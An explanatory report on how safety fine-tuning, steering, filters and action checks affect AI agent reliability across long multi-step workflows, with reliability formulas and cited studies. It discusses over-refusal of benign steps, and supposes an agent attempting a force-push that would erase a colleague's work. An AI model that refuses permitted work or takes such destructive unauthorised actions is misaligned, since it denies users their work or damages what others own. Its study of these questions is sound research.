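# Do safety interventions make AI agents less reliable over long workflows?

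## Agents, safety interventions and what reliability means

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action such as running a command or opening a file, reading the result, and then choosing again. Each turn of the loop is a step, and a workflow is a task that takes many dependent steps. Companies use agents to repair software, change bookings, process refunds and route internal requests. Safety interventions are changes that a developer or provider makes to an agent to prevent harm. Some alter the model itself, through training or adjustments to its internal computations. Others are separate programs that inspect what the model reads, writes or is about to do. Any of them can disrupt legitimate work by mistake. Because an intervention acts repeatedly during a workflow, and later steps depend on the ones it has disrupted, tests of single answers are a poor guide to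 how much it affects the whole task.

### The agent loop

The basic agent design goes back to ReAct, a 2023 method in which a model repeatedly writes out its reasoning, takes an action, and observes the result. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes it as still the dominant pattern.

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program offers it tools (a command line, a file editor, a web search) and runs the tool calls it writes. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and descriptions of the tools. If the model replies with a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model replies with a message that contains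 no tool call.

Take a coding job, adapted from an example in the documentation that Anthropic publishes for its own coding agent, Claude Code. A user's login tests are failing. The user asks the agent to find the fault, repair it and push the repair, which means uploading it to the repository that the whole team shares. A short run might go like this:

1. The agent runs the tests. Three fail, and the error messages go into the prompt.
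2. It opens the login code and the test file.
3. It edits the login code.
4. It runs the tests again, and all three pass.
5. It pushes the change to its working branch, a separate line of development that colleagues can review before they merge it.
6. It writes a message to the user, and the loop ends.

Real jobs are often longer. Restructuring a login module and updating its tests can take dozens of tool calls by Anthropic's account, and Bolin allows for hundreds. (The two companies use the word "turn" differently. At Anthropic it is one pass through the loop; at OpenAI it is everything between a user's request and the final message. "Step" avoids the clash.)

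Each step depends on earlier ones. A misreading at step 2 can cause a bad edit at step 3, which the push then uploads. The program also resends the whole history each time, so a mistaken conclusion at step 2 is still in the prompt at step 40. Codex and Claude Code replace the older part of the history with something shorter only when it approaches the limit of what the model can take in at once. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a session may be lost when this happens. A user's permission to push could be lost the same way, and a later push would then look unauthorised.

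### Where each intervention acts

An internal safety intervention is a safety measure that the developer or provider builds into the model or the service around it. A user's own instruction, such as "leave the payment code alone", does not count, even if it makes the agent more cautious. Claude Code's rules about which actions to block are a borderline case, because users can edit the defaults. Only the rules that ship with it count as internal.

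The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates safeguards that developers train into a model from those that monitor and control it in use. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) makes a finer distinction, based on what each method changes. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Steering changes the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes for each piece of text. Prompting changes only the input.

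Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or resist malicious instructions. Because it changes the model's weights, its effects are present at every step, including the many that carry no risk. It can make the model refuse a harmless step instead of making a tool call. A message without a tool call ends the loop, so a refusal at step 3 can end the whole job with the tests still failing.

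Steering adds a direction that represents a concept, such as refusal, to a model's activations at certain layers as it generates text. Researchers can find this direction by subtracting the model's activations on one set of prompts from those on a contrasting set. Unlike fine-tuning, steering is easy to switch off, but while it is on, it can affect everything the model writes, including file paths and command arguments.

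Some methods fall between the two. *CLEAR* (2026) leaves the original weights W frozen and trains a separate safety adjustment ΔW. For each prompt, a gate uses the model's internal state to estimate how strongly to apply the adjustment, from 0 to 1. The altered layer computes h′ = (W + gΔW)h, where h is the incoming activation and g is the gate's estimate. When g = 0, the model behaves like the original. This is attractive for agents because most of their steps are harmless. But an agent's prompt fills up with files and error messages, and password-handling code in a login module might raise g regardless of the user's intentions.

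Filters are classifiers, separate from the model, that block or reroute the inputs or outputs they flag. Sometimes they use a fallback, which hands the request to a less capable model. An agent's input includes every tool result as well as the user's request. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore places input filters at the stage where the agent perceives its surroundings, and permission gates at the later stage where it acts.

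Those gates are action checks, which are classifiers or rules that judge each proposed action before the program carries it out. *AgentTrust* (2026) shows how they differ from text filters, using the example of a command that wipes an entire disk. Llama Guard, a widely used text classifier, can judge the command only by the words around it, while an action check can use the fact that the deletion is irreversible.

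Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes in detail one such system, in which a second model approves or denies actions in the user's place. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead without its approval, while shell commands and network requests need it. In the login job, steps 2 and 3 therefore skip the check by default, while steps 1, 4 and 5 go through it. The agent receives a denial as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer route, and continues working. This disrupts the work less than a refusal by the model would, at least if another route exists. Auto mode is now the default on four of Claude Code's subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

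| Intervention | What it changes or inspects | When it acts | Possible misfire in the login job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety fine-tuning | The model's weights | Every step | The model declines to edit the login code and the loop ends |
| Steering | The model's activations | Every step while it is on | The model writes a faulty command or file path |
| Filter | Text entering or leaving the model | Whenever text passes through it | Password-handling code triggers a fallback to a weaker model |
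| Action check | A proposed tool call | Just before execution | The check blocks the push to the working branch |

### Three terms for the cost

Over-refusal is the refusal of a legitimate request or step. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) applies the term to any benign task, even one that involves sensitive material, such as translating a threatening letter. It also classifies replies as refusals if they suggest alternatives without doing what the user asked. In agents, these replies are easy to miss because they sound helpful, but they end the loop just as an outright refusal does.

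The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a filter or check blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of dangerous items that it lets through. Lowering one usually raises the other. The items Anthropic counts are tool calls, and a rate per call differs from a rate per job when one job contains dozens of calls.

The alignment tax is the capability a model loses through training meant to make it safer or better behaved. This loss can appear as slightly worse code, even when the model refuses nothing. The stated purpose of *CLEAR* is to reduce this tax.

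### What counts as reliable

A reliable agent finishes the task correctly, does so repeatedly, and causes no unauthorised damage. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) draws on the engineering of physical systems and reaches nearly the same standard, which is the probability that a system performs correctly and without unacceptable side effects across repeated demands.

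Repetition has its own metric. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark built around tasks such as customer service, introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all of k independent attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of them does. That suits a programmer who can test ten attempts and keep the one that works. It suits a customer waiting for a single refund much less. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

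pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With 18 successes in 20 attempts, pass^1 is 0.90, pass^2 is 153/190 or about 0.81, and pass^20 is zero.

Two agents can have the same average success rate but differ in reliability. Suppose one agent always solves nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth, while another has a 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both average 90%, but the first agent's pass^20, the share of tasks solved on all 20 attempts, is still 90%, while the second's expected pass^20 is about 12%. A user can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but the second could fail on any of them.

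*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to 507 business workflows, with 20 attempts at each. Every attempt starts with a fresh copy of the company's records and a simulated user who gives some details only when the agent asks. Afterwards, code compares the records with what they should be, and the attempt fails if any effect is wrong, missing or extra. An agent that refunds the right order but also alters another customer's account therefore fails. Few other benchmarks test correctness, repeatability and unintended damage together. However, the workflows are fairly short, averaging between 4.4 and 8.8 actions depending on the type of business, with a maximum of 19. The 20 in pass^20 is the number of attempts.

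Consistency alone is too weak a standard. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score it as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The score is 1 when p is either 1 or 0, so an agent that refuses the task on every attempt is perfectly consistent. They designed the score to measure consistency separately from ability, but this means that a safety intervention could raise it by making an agent fail every time. They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score because, they argue, an average would hide a rare catastrophe.

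### When a blocked step is a success

Claude Code's default rules allow the agent to push to its working branch but not directly to the main branch. They also bar force-pushes, which overwrite the history already in the repository.

Suppose at step 5 the agent attempts the ordinary push the user asked for, and the check blocks it by mistake. The tests pass on the agent's machine, but the team receives nothing. Unless the agent finds another permitted way to deliver the work, the intervention has caused the job to fail.

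Now suppose that a colleague has added work to the same branch in the meantime. The ordinary push fails, and the agent tries a force-push that would erase the colleague's work. Blocking the force-push prevents damage that nobody authorised. If the agent then merges the two sets of changes and pushes normally, the block has made the run more reliable. If it stops and asks, the repair is late, but Pan and colleagues count a justified stop or a handover to a human as reliable behaviour. A benchmark that checked only whether the repair arrived would wrongly score the force-push as a success and the block as a loss.

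In the awkward cases, it is unclear what the user has authorised. Anthropic gives the example of a user who says "clean up the PR", where a PR is a proposed change awaiting review. Cleaning it up might include a force-push, but the user did not mention one.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests both for acting when the agent should refuse and for refusing when it should act. Its tasks come in pairs that share a setting but differ in one detail, which makes acting right in one task and wrong in the other. An agent earns credit only if it gets both right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random can expect at most 25%. Stopping silently halfway also earns nothing, because the agent has to refuse openly or ask. Timing counts too, since an agent that cancels a flight before checking for a replacement seat has already done the harm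 when it reports the problem.

### From one answer to a hundred steps

Liu and colleagues point out that tests of refusal have mostly graded a single response, with no tools for the model to use and nothing in the outside world for it to damage. If such a test showed that an intervention lowered a model's score from 90 correct answers in 100 to 89, we still wouldn't know how the intervention would affect a login repair that takes a hundred steps.

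The one-point drop is compatible with three kinds of loss over longer workflows. The loss could be fixed at about one point, as it would be if the intervention made the model refuse an occasional job at the outset but didn't affect its work after that. It could be a per-step loss, where the chance of success is slightly lower at every step and the total loss grows with the length of the job. Or it could be self-reinforcing, where the first refusal or block stays in the prompt and makes the next one more likely, so failures become more frequent towards the end of a run. Telling these apart would require running the same agent, with and without the intervention, on workflows of different lengths and recording where in each run it goes wrong.

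## How a small loss at each step becomes a failed workflow

A one-point drop in reliability is hardly noticeable in a single answer, but it can ruin a long chain of them. The simplest model of a workflow treats it as n steps in a row, all of which must succeed:

S(n) = a × p^n

S(n) is the chance of finishing, a is the chance that the agent starts properly (by accepting the job, for example), and p is the chance that any one step succeeds. The formula multiplies these probabilities, so the agent gets through the first step with probability a × p, the second with probability a × p × p, and so on.

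An agent that always starts (a = 1) and completes each step with probability p = 0.99 finishes a 100-step workflow 36.6% of the time. If an intervention lowers p to 0.98, the agent finishes 13.3% of the time.

The formula can also be solved for the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate, s. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives this length as H = ln(s) / ln(p) when a = 1. For s = 0.5, H is about 69 steps when p = 0.99 and 34 when p = 0.98. When p is close to 1, doubling the failure rate per step roughly halves H.

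The same added failure rate therefore shortens the 50% length most for the most reliable agents. Suppose an intervention adds 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate at every step. The 50% length falls from 69 steps to 63 for an agent that already fails 1% of its steps, and from 693 to 346 for one that fails only 0.1%. On a 100-step workflow, though, both agents lose a little under 10% of their successes.

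The model assumes that all steps are equally hard, that they succeed or fail independently, and that a single failed step makes the whole workflow fail. It also assumes that the intervention affects every step. An action check that covers only shell commands can cause failures only at those steps, so for that check n should be the number of shell commands.

### Adding recovery

Agents often notice their failures. In the login job, a failing test at step 4 would lead the agent to revise the code. If the agent repairs a share r of its failed steps, the failure rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). With a 2% failure rate and 80% of failures repaired, 0.4% of steps remain failed, and the agent finishes about 67% of 100-step workflows instead of 13%.

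An intervention can therefore make an agent less reliable without causing more mistakes. If it blocks some of the commands the agent uses to undo its errors, and r falls from 80% to 60%, the agent finishes only 45% of the same workflows.

This formula assumes that repairs happen at once, but Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a model in which errors linger. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated by an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. If agents never repair anything, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about 60% survive. The simpler formula gives nearly the same answer. With those odds, a contaminated run recovers five times out of six, so 0.5% of steps cause lasting damage, and 0.995^100 is 61%. Wang and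 colleagues chose the numbers for illustration, so they aren't evidence of how often real agents recover.

### Three patterns of loss

As tasks get longer, the ratio of the agent's success rate with the intervention to its rate without it changes differently for each of the three kinds of loss.

A fixed loss lowers a, so the ratio is the same at every length. A per-step loss lowers p or r, so the ratio falls geometrically with length. If p drops to p′ and there is no recovery, the ratio is (p′/p)^n. If a loss reinforces itself, as when an agent keeps retrying a call that a check has blocked, the ratio starts close to 1 and falls slowly at first, because short runs often end before anything goes wrong.

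The table gives an example of each kind of loss. Without the intervention, the agent makes an error on 2% of steps and repairs 80% of those errors. The fixed loss makes it refuse one job in ten at the start. The per-step loss doubles its error rate to 4%. With the self-reinforcing loss, the error rate stays at 2% until the first error and then triples to 6%, so the success rate over n steps is 2 × 0.988^n − 0.98^n. The figures in brackets are ratios to the success rate without the intervention.

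| Steps | No intervention | Fixed loss | Per-step loss | Self-reinforcing loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 86% (0.90) | 92% (0.96) | 96% (0.99) |
| 50 | 82% | 74% (0.90) | 67% (0.82) | 73% (0.89) |
| 100 | 67% | 60% (0.90) | 45% (0.67) | 47% (0.69) |
| 200 | 45% | 40% (0.90) | 20% (0.45) | 16% (0.36) |

In a test on ten-step tasks, the fixed loss would look like the worst of the three, and the self-reinforcing loss would probably not show up. At 200 steps the order is reversed. At 100 steps the per-step and self-reinforcing losses look almost the same, so a benchmark that uses only one length can't distinguish them. Step-by-step records can, because under a per-step loss an error at step 80 is equally likely whether or not the run already had one.

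Real interventions may also affect only some tasks. Suppose a filter reacts only to password-handling code. The ratio, averaged over all tasks, would at first fall with task length and then level off at the share of tasks without such code. On long tasks this would look like a fixed loss, even though the filter was adding failures at every step of the tasks it affected.

### When errors lead to more errors

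The studies below measure how models and agents fail over long tasks in general, and none of them tests a safety intervention. They show how far real agents depart from the simple model.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether p stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the result. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The main tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3, two openly available model families, in sizes from 4 to 32 billion parameters. In these tests, the models had to answer without reasoning first.

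All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A constant p would have to be about 0.955 to produce that result, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect start. Accuracy on individual turns did fall as the runs went on. Wrong totals carried over from earlier turns can't explain the drop, because Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong.

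Accuracy may have fallen because the prompt grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones at a chosen error rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. In their explanation, training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

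Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but they were still vulnerable to earlier errors. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a flawless history, but less accurate when errors were planted in that history. Thinking models, which reason before they answer, didn't get worse after errors. The thinking versions of Qwen3 were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because thinking models are trained partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results instead of likely text, and because the program deletes their old reasoning from the prompt, so they start each turn afresh. Showing ordinary models only their most recent turns also helped, while telling models to check their own work had mixed results.

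It is unclear how far thinking models' resistance to self-conditioning extends to agents. Sinha and colleagues found that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. An agent repairing a login module can't ignore its earlier work, because the code it edited at step 3 is the code it has to test at step 4. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that something like self-conditioning contributed to about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game). These estimates are rough because it is often debatable whether a given step in such tasks was a mistake. The experiments with wrong sums also don't show whether a history of refusals makes further refusals more likely.

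A single error can also do lasting damage without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time. The model had to number each record, add two figures and flag any code it had seen before. Without interference, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then altered one line of the history so that the count was too high by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When every later message began with the correct count, the model returned to the correct numbering within two steps in all 20 runs.

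*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the same problem in agents' working materials. An agent may leave a filter out of a database query or use a wrong ID, and the error persists because the agent treats it as correct in later steps. It patches the symptoms without rechecking its assumptions. In the formulas, this corresponds to a low r, while self-conditioning corresponds to a falling p.

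Serval's other results are relevant to safety measures that add text to the prompt, such as repeated warnings. When irrelevant text preceded every record, the numbering failed in all 20 runs. Repeating the task's own rules before every record did not help, and in every run the model made a mistake in recognising duplicates within 25 steps. These results come from one small model without reasoning, so they are only a reason to test repeated warnings on agents.

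Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. In their main experiment, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan with a meal or venue in each square. They paused 319 runs just after the agent had entered a wrong value, had one of the two models take over, and counted how many of the next few unfinished squares that model got right.

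The models got 50% right when the history was unaltered. When Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote the history to show the correct value but left the wrong one in the grid, the score fell to 44%, which suggests that visible errors were not the main problem. A note that pointed out the error and gave the correct value raised the score to 66%, compared with 51% for a note of the same length with no useful information.

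Unlike the running-sum experiment, this one tested the repair of one error rather than the rate of new ones. The models were also continuing runs that other models had begun, and most used all 24 steps they were allowed, so some of the difference may come from unfinished work. Still, the result suggests that current agents do better with an accurate record of an error than with a false record that shows no error.

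A second experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues used simulated everyday apps. When a database change failed, agents completed 28% of tasks if they received a false success message, compared with 45% if the message reported the failure. An action check that silently dropped a command could do similar harm, while one that reported the block would give the agent a chance to find another way to do the task.

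In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) examined whether steps in ordinary tool use depend on one another. In about 7,000 runs, 22 models each tried 108 tasks three times, usually over about 20 turns. Lee counted a tool as on-path for a task if more than half of the successful runs by other model families used it. An off-path call raised the chance that the next call would also be off-path by 22.7 percentage points, against a baseline of 18.1%.

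Lee's estimate compares calls within the same run, so it doesn't simply reflect a difference between good runs and bad ones. But an off-path call isn't necessarily a mistake, and tool calls tend to come in bunches. An agent that opens an unusual program often has good reason to use it twice in a row. The effect was slightly stronger in runs that failed (24.7 points) than in runs that succeeded (20.7), as one would expect if some of it reflected real trouble. Lee also found that staying on the usual path mattered less in longer tasks, perhaps because they leave more room to recover.

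Wang and colleagues collected other figures that also suggest one error makes another more likely. For example, when SWE-agent, an early coding agent, ran on GPT-4, 90.5% of its edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did so after a failed edit. Wang and colleagues point out that a hard task could cause both the first failure and the second. The running-sum experiment avoids this problem because Sinha and colleagues planted the errors themselves, so it remains the best evidence that one error causes another, although it is also the most artificial.

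### Half-lives and time horizons

Another way to test the simple model is to see how success rates fall as tasks get longer. Much of the data comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures or estimates how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, runs agents on the same tasks and fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success to the human working time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve predicts that it will succeed half the time.

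Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. This is S(n) = p^n with human minutes in place of steps, and it makes the 50% horizon a half-life. Doubling a task's length would then square the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth.

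Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio between them was 0.25, and Ord considered the gap from the predicted 0.32 to be within the margin of error. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

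In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had used a curve with one more parameter, k, which can be written as

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k),

where t is the length of the task and T is the 50% horizon. With k = 1 this is Ord's half-life model. With k below 1, the failure rate falls as tasks get longer. Every model had a k below 1, and most were around 0.6. At k = 0.6, an agent succeeds on 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, instead of 25%.

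A falling failure rate can be compatible with self-conditioning. Ord noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve. Suppose an agent fails 0.1% of steps on half its tasks and 5% on the other half. It completes about 46% of 100-step tasks, nearly all of them from the easy half. At 200 steps it still completes about 41%, whereas a single constant failure rate for all tasks would predict 21% (46% squared). The failure rate appears to fall because the hard tasks fail early and leave mostly easy ones, even though the rate is constant within every task.

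Agents' results do show this kind of mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied only on the rest. In Lee's data, 77.5% of model-task pairs had the same outcome in all three runs. So a curve drawn across different tasks can't show whether an agent becomes more or less reliable during a run. A comparison of agents with and without a safety intervention needs to use the same tasks for both.

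Human minutes are a poor stand-in for steps, too. METR stresses that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, since they don't depend on one another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

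*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's 2025 paper on the method, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. In the terms used here, the growth came largely from increases in p and r, which a badly designed safety intervention would reduce.

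METR published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did less well where success depends on judgment. When they had to design new AI evaluations, for instance, METR's staff found none of the results useful.

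Estimates for individual models can be very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR labelled all estimates above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it was using then.

Even a week-long 50% horizon is a poor guide to whether an agent has the near-perfect reliability that many workflows need. On Ord's original model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of up to 35 minutes. With k = 0.6, the limit would be about two minutes. Ord calls such 99% horizons deeply uncertain, and METR doesn't publish them because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. This is a serious gap for research on safety interventions, because a filter that lowers p from 0.999 to 0.998 halves the length of workflow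 an agent can manage, but very few benchmarks could detect the difference on short tasks.

### Runs that go well and runs that derail

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks. It concludes that the independence of errors is a useful starting assumption but not an established law, because many runs either go well or go completely wrong.

Their main example is Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Capable models made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs in which it made a mistake, such as misreading a delivery schedule or forgetting an order, and then fell into a loop from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns weren't clearly linked to the model running out of room in its prompt. Chen and colleagues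 say that researchers can't yet reliably predict what triggers them.

If errors were independent, a 2% error rate over 100 steps would produce an average of two errors per run, and only about 1.5% of runs would contain six or more. If most runs have no errors and a few have dozens, the errors are clustering. Averages can hide this clustering. An intervention that raised the share of derailed runs from 3% to 6% would lower the average success rate by only three percentage points. Most users would notice nothing, but the few whose runs derailed could lose a day's work. Evaluators of safety interventions should therefore report how errors are spread across runs as well as the average.

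To study how such failures begin, Wang and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's model, read the full records of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems and identify the earliest fault that led to each failure. Half of these faults occurred within the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31% of runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error.

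The sample deliberately excludes every run in which an agent made a mistake, fixed it and went on to succeed, so we can't estimate r from these figures. They also seem at odds with Lee, who found no clear difference between the tools used in successful and failed runs until three-quarters of the way through. A likely explanation is that an agent with a false belief can keep using the normal tools for a long time. The early faults suggest that the timing of safety interventions matters. An agent whose search is wrongly blocked at step 3 has far more time to build on a guess than one whose search is wrongly blocked at step 90.

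The records also include failures involving a safety measure, although Wang and colleagues didn't set out to test one. In a wider scan, they found that a provider's content filter had cut off the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system with one coordinator and several specialist agents. The surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had written, and a user who received it would have had no sign that the filter had stopped the work. The collection contains only failures and has no matching runs without the filter, so it doesn't show how often filters spoil a job or how many of these runs would otherwise have succeeded.

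## Safety fine-tuning and the loss of tool-use skill

Safety fine-tuning affects every step of a workflow, so it could lower p, the chance that each step succeeds. Researchers have studied how much it worsens single answers since 2021, but have only recently begun to measure its effect on agents. The results for agents range from a near-collapse of tool use to a clear improvement. The training data, the training method and the model's initial skill all seem to affect the outcome.

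### How refusal training works

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples. Each example pairs a request, x, with the response the developer wants, y, such as a refusal of a harmful request. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, y includes the reasoning too. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, give the quantity that training minimises as

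L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log f_θ(y | x),

where θ stands for the model's weights, N is the number of examples, and f_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives the wanted response. Each update shifts the weights slightly to make those responses more likely. The formula contains no term for maths or tool calls, so if the examples don't include them, nothing in the training protects them.

In other methods, a person or another model compares two responses to the same request, and training makes the preferred one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a grader scores them. Developers use the same techniques to teach models to ignore malicious instructions, as in StruQ and SecAlign.

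Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, derive how much reasoning ability a single update costs. Let g_s be the gradient of the safety loss (the direction in which that loss rises fastest) and g_r the gradient of the reasoning loss. Training moves the weights against both. To a first approximation, adding the safety part to an update costs

−η⟨g_s, g_r⟩

in reasoning performance, where η is the size of the update and ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is the inner product of the two gradients. The cost is positive only when the inner product is negative, which means that the two goals pull the weights in conflicting directions.

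Sun, Liu and their colleagues remove the part of the safety gradient that conflicts with the reasoning gradient. In a model with only two weights, suppose the reasoning gradient is g_r = (1, 0) and the safety gradient is g_s = (−1, 2). Their inner product is −1, so the safety update would harm reasoning. Replacing g_s with (0, 2) removes the harm and keeps most of the safety signal. The researchers report that the method made models of 1.5 to 671 billion parameters safer without reducing their general reasoning ability. But it protects only the skills represented in the reasoning data, which here covers maths, coding and other questions with checkable answers. To protect tool use, a developer would have to add examples of it.

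Refusal training could disrupt tool calls in at least three ways. A tool call must follow a strict format, with the right function name and arguments, whereas refusals are ordinary prose, so training on many refusals could make the model more likely to write prose where the program needs a call. In the login job, an agent that wrote "I'll run the tests now" without calling the tool would end the loop at step 1.

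The model could also learn to avoid tools altogether if most tool requests in its training data ended in refusals. And it could learn to reason less, because some datasets pair every refusal with the same short reasoning. Less reasoning could lower both p and r, the share of errors that the agent repairs. It might also make early errors lead to later ones, since in the running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues, only the models that reasoned first were unaffected by their earlier mistakes.

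### The alignment tax before agents

According to Xie and colleagues, the first study of the alignment tax was Askell and colleagues' *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Askell and colleagues found that simple measures, such as a prompt showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, did not make large models perform worse. In 2022, however, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that training InstructGPT on human preferences lowered its scores on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of the original training text back in greatly reduced the decline.

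Lin and colleagues later found losses in the same two skills and in general question answering, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). Model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model, worked best of the remedies they tried.

The same survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. Another survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), warns against assuming the loss is unavoidable, because the studies behind that view measure different things under different conditions. The evidence on agents supports this warning, since several models became better at ordinary tasks after safety training.

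### The "safety tax" on reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied models already trained to reason at length. This training had made the models better at maths and science but also more willing to answer harmful questions. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned them on 1,000 safety examples, going through the set five times and updating all the weights.

They compared two datasets. DirectRefusal, which they built, pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a flat refusal. SafeChain, from an earlier study, contains long reasoning written by another model. They measured safety by the share of 1,000 harmful questions that a model answered harmfully.

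On s1.1-32B, the study's main model, DirectRefusal cut the share of harmful questions answered harmfully from 60.4% to 0.8%. However, average accuracy on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% the original model had scored before any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy only to 56.3%, but the model still answered 30.8% of the harmful questions harmfully.

The SafeChain paper had reported that training on its dataset improved some reasoning scores. Huang and colleagues found losses on all three tests, though they used only 1,000 of the dataset's roughly 40,000 examples. SafeChain did almost no harm to one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, whose score on science questions fell by only one point. The reasoning in SafeChain came from a close relative of that model, so Huang and colleagues suggested that safety examples might do less damage if they resemble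 what the model would write anyway.

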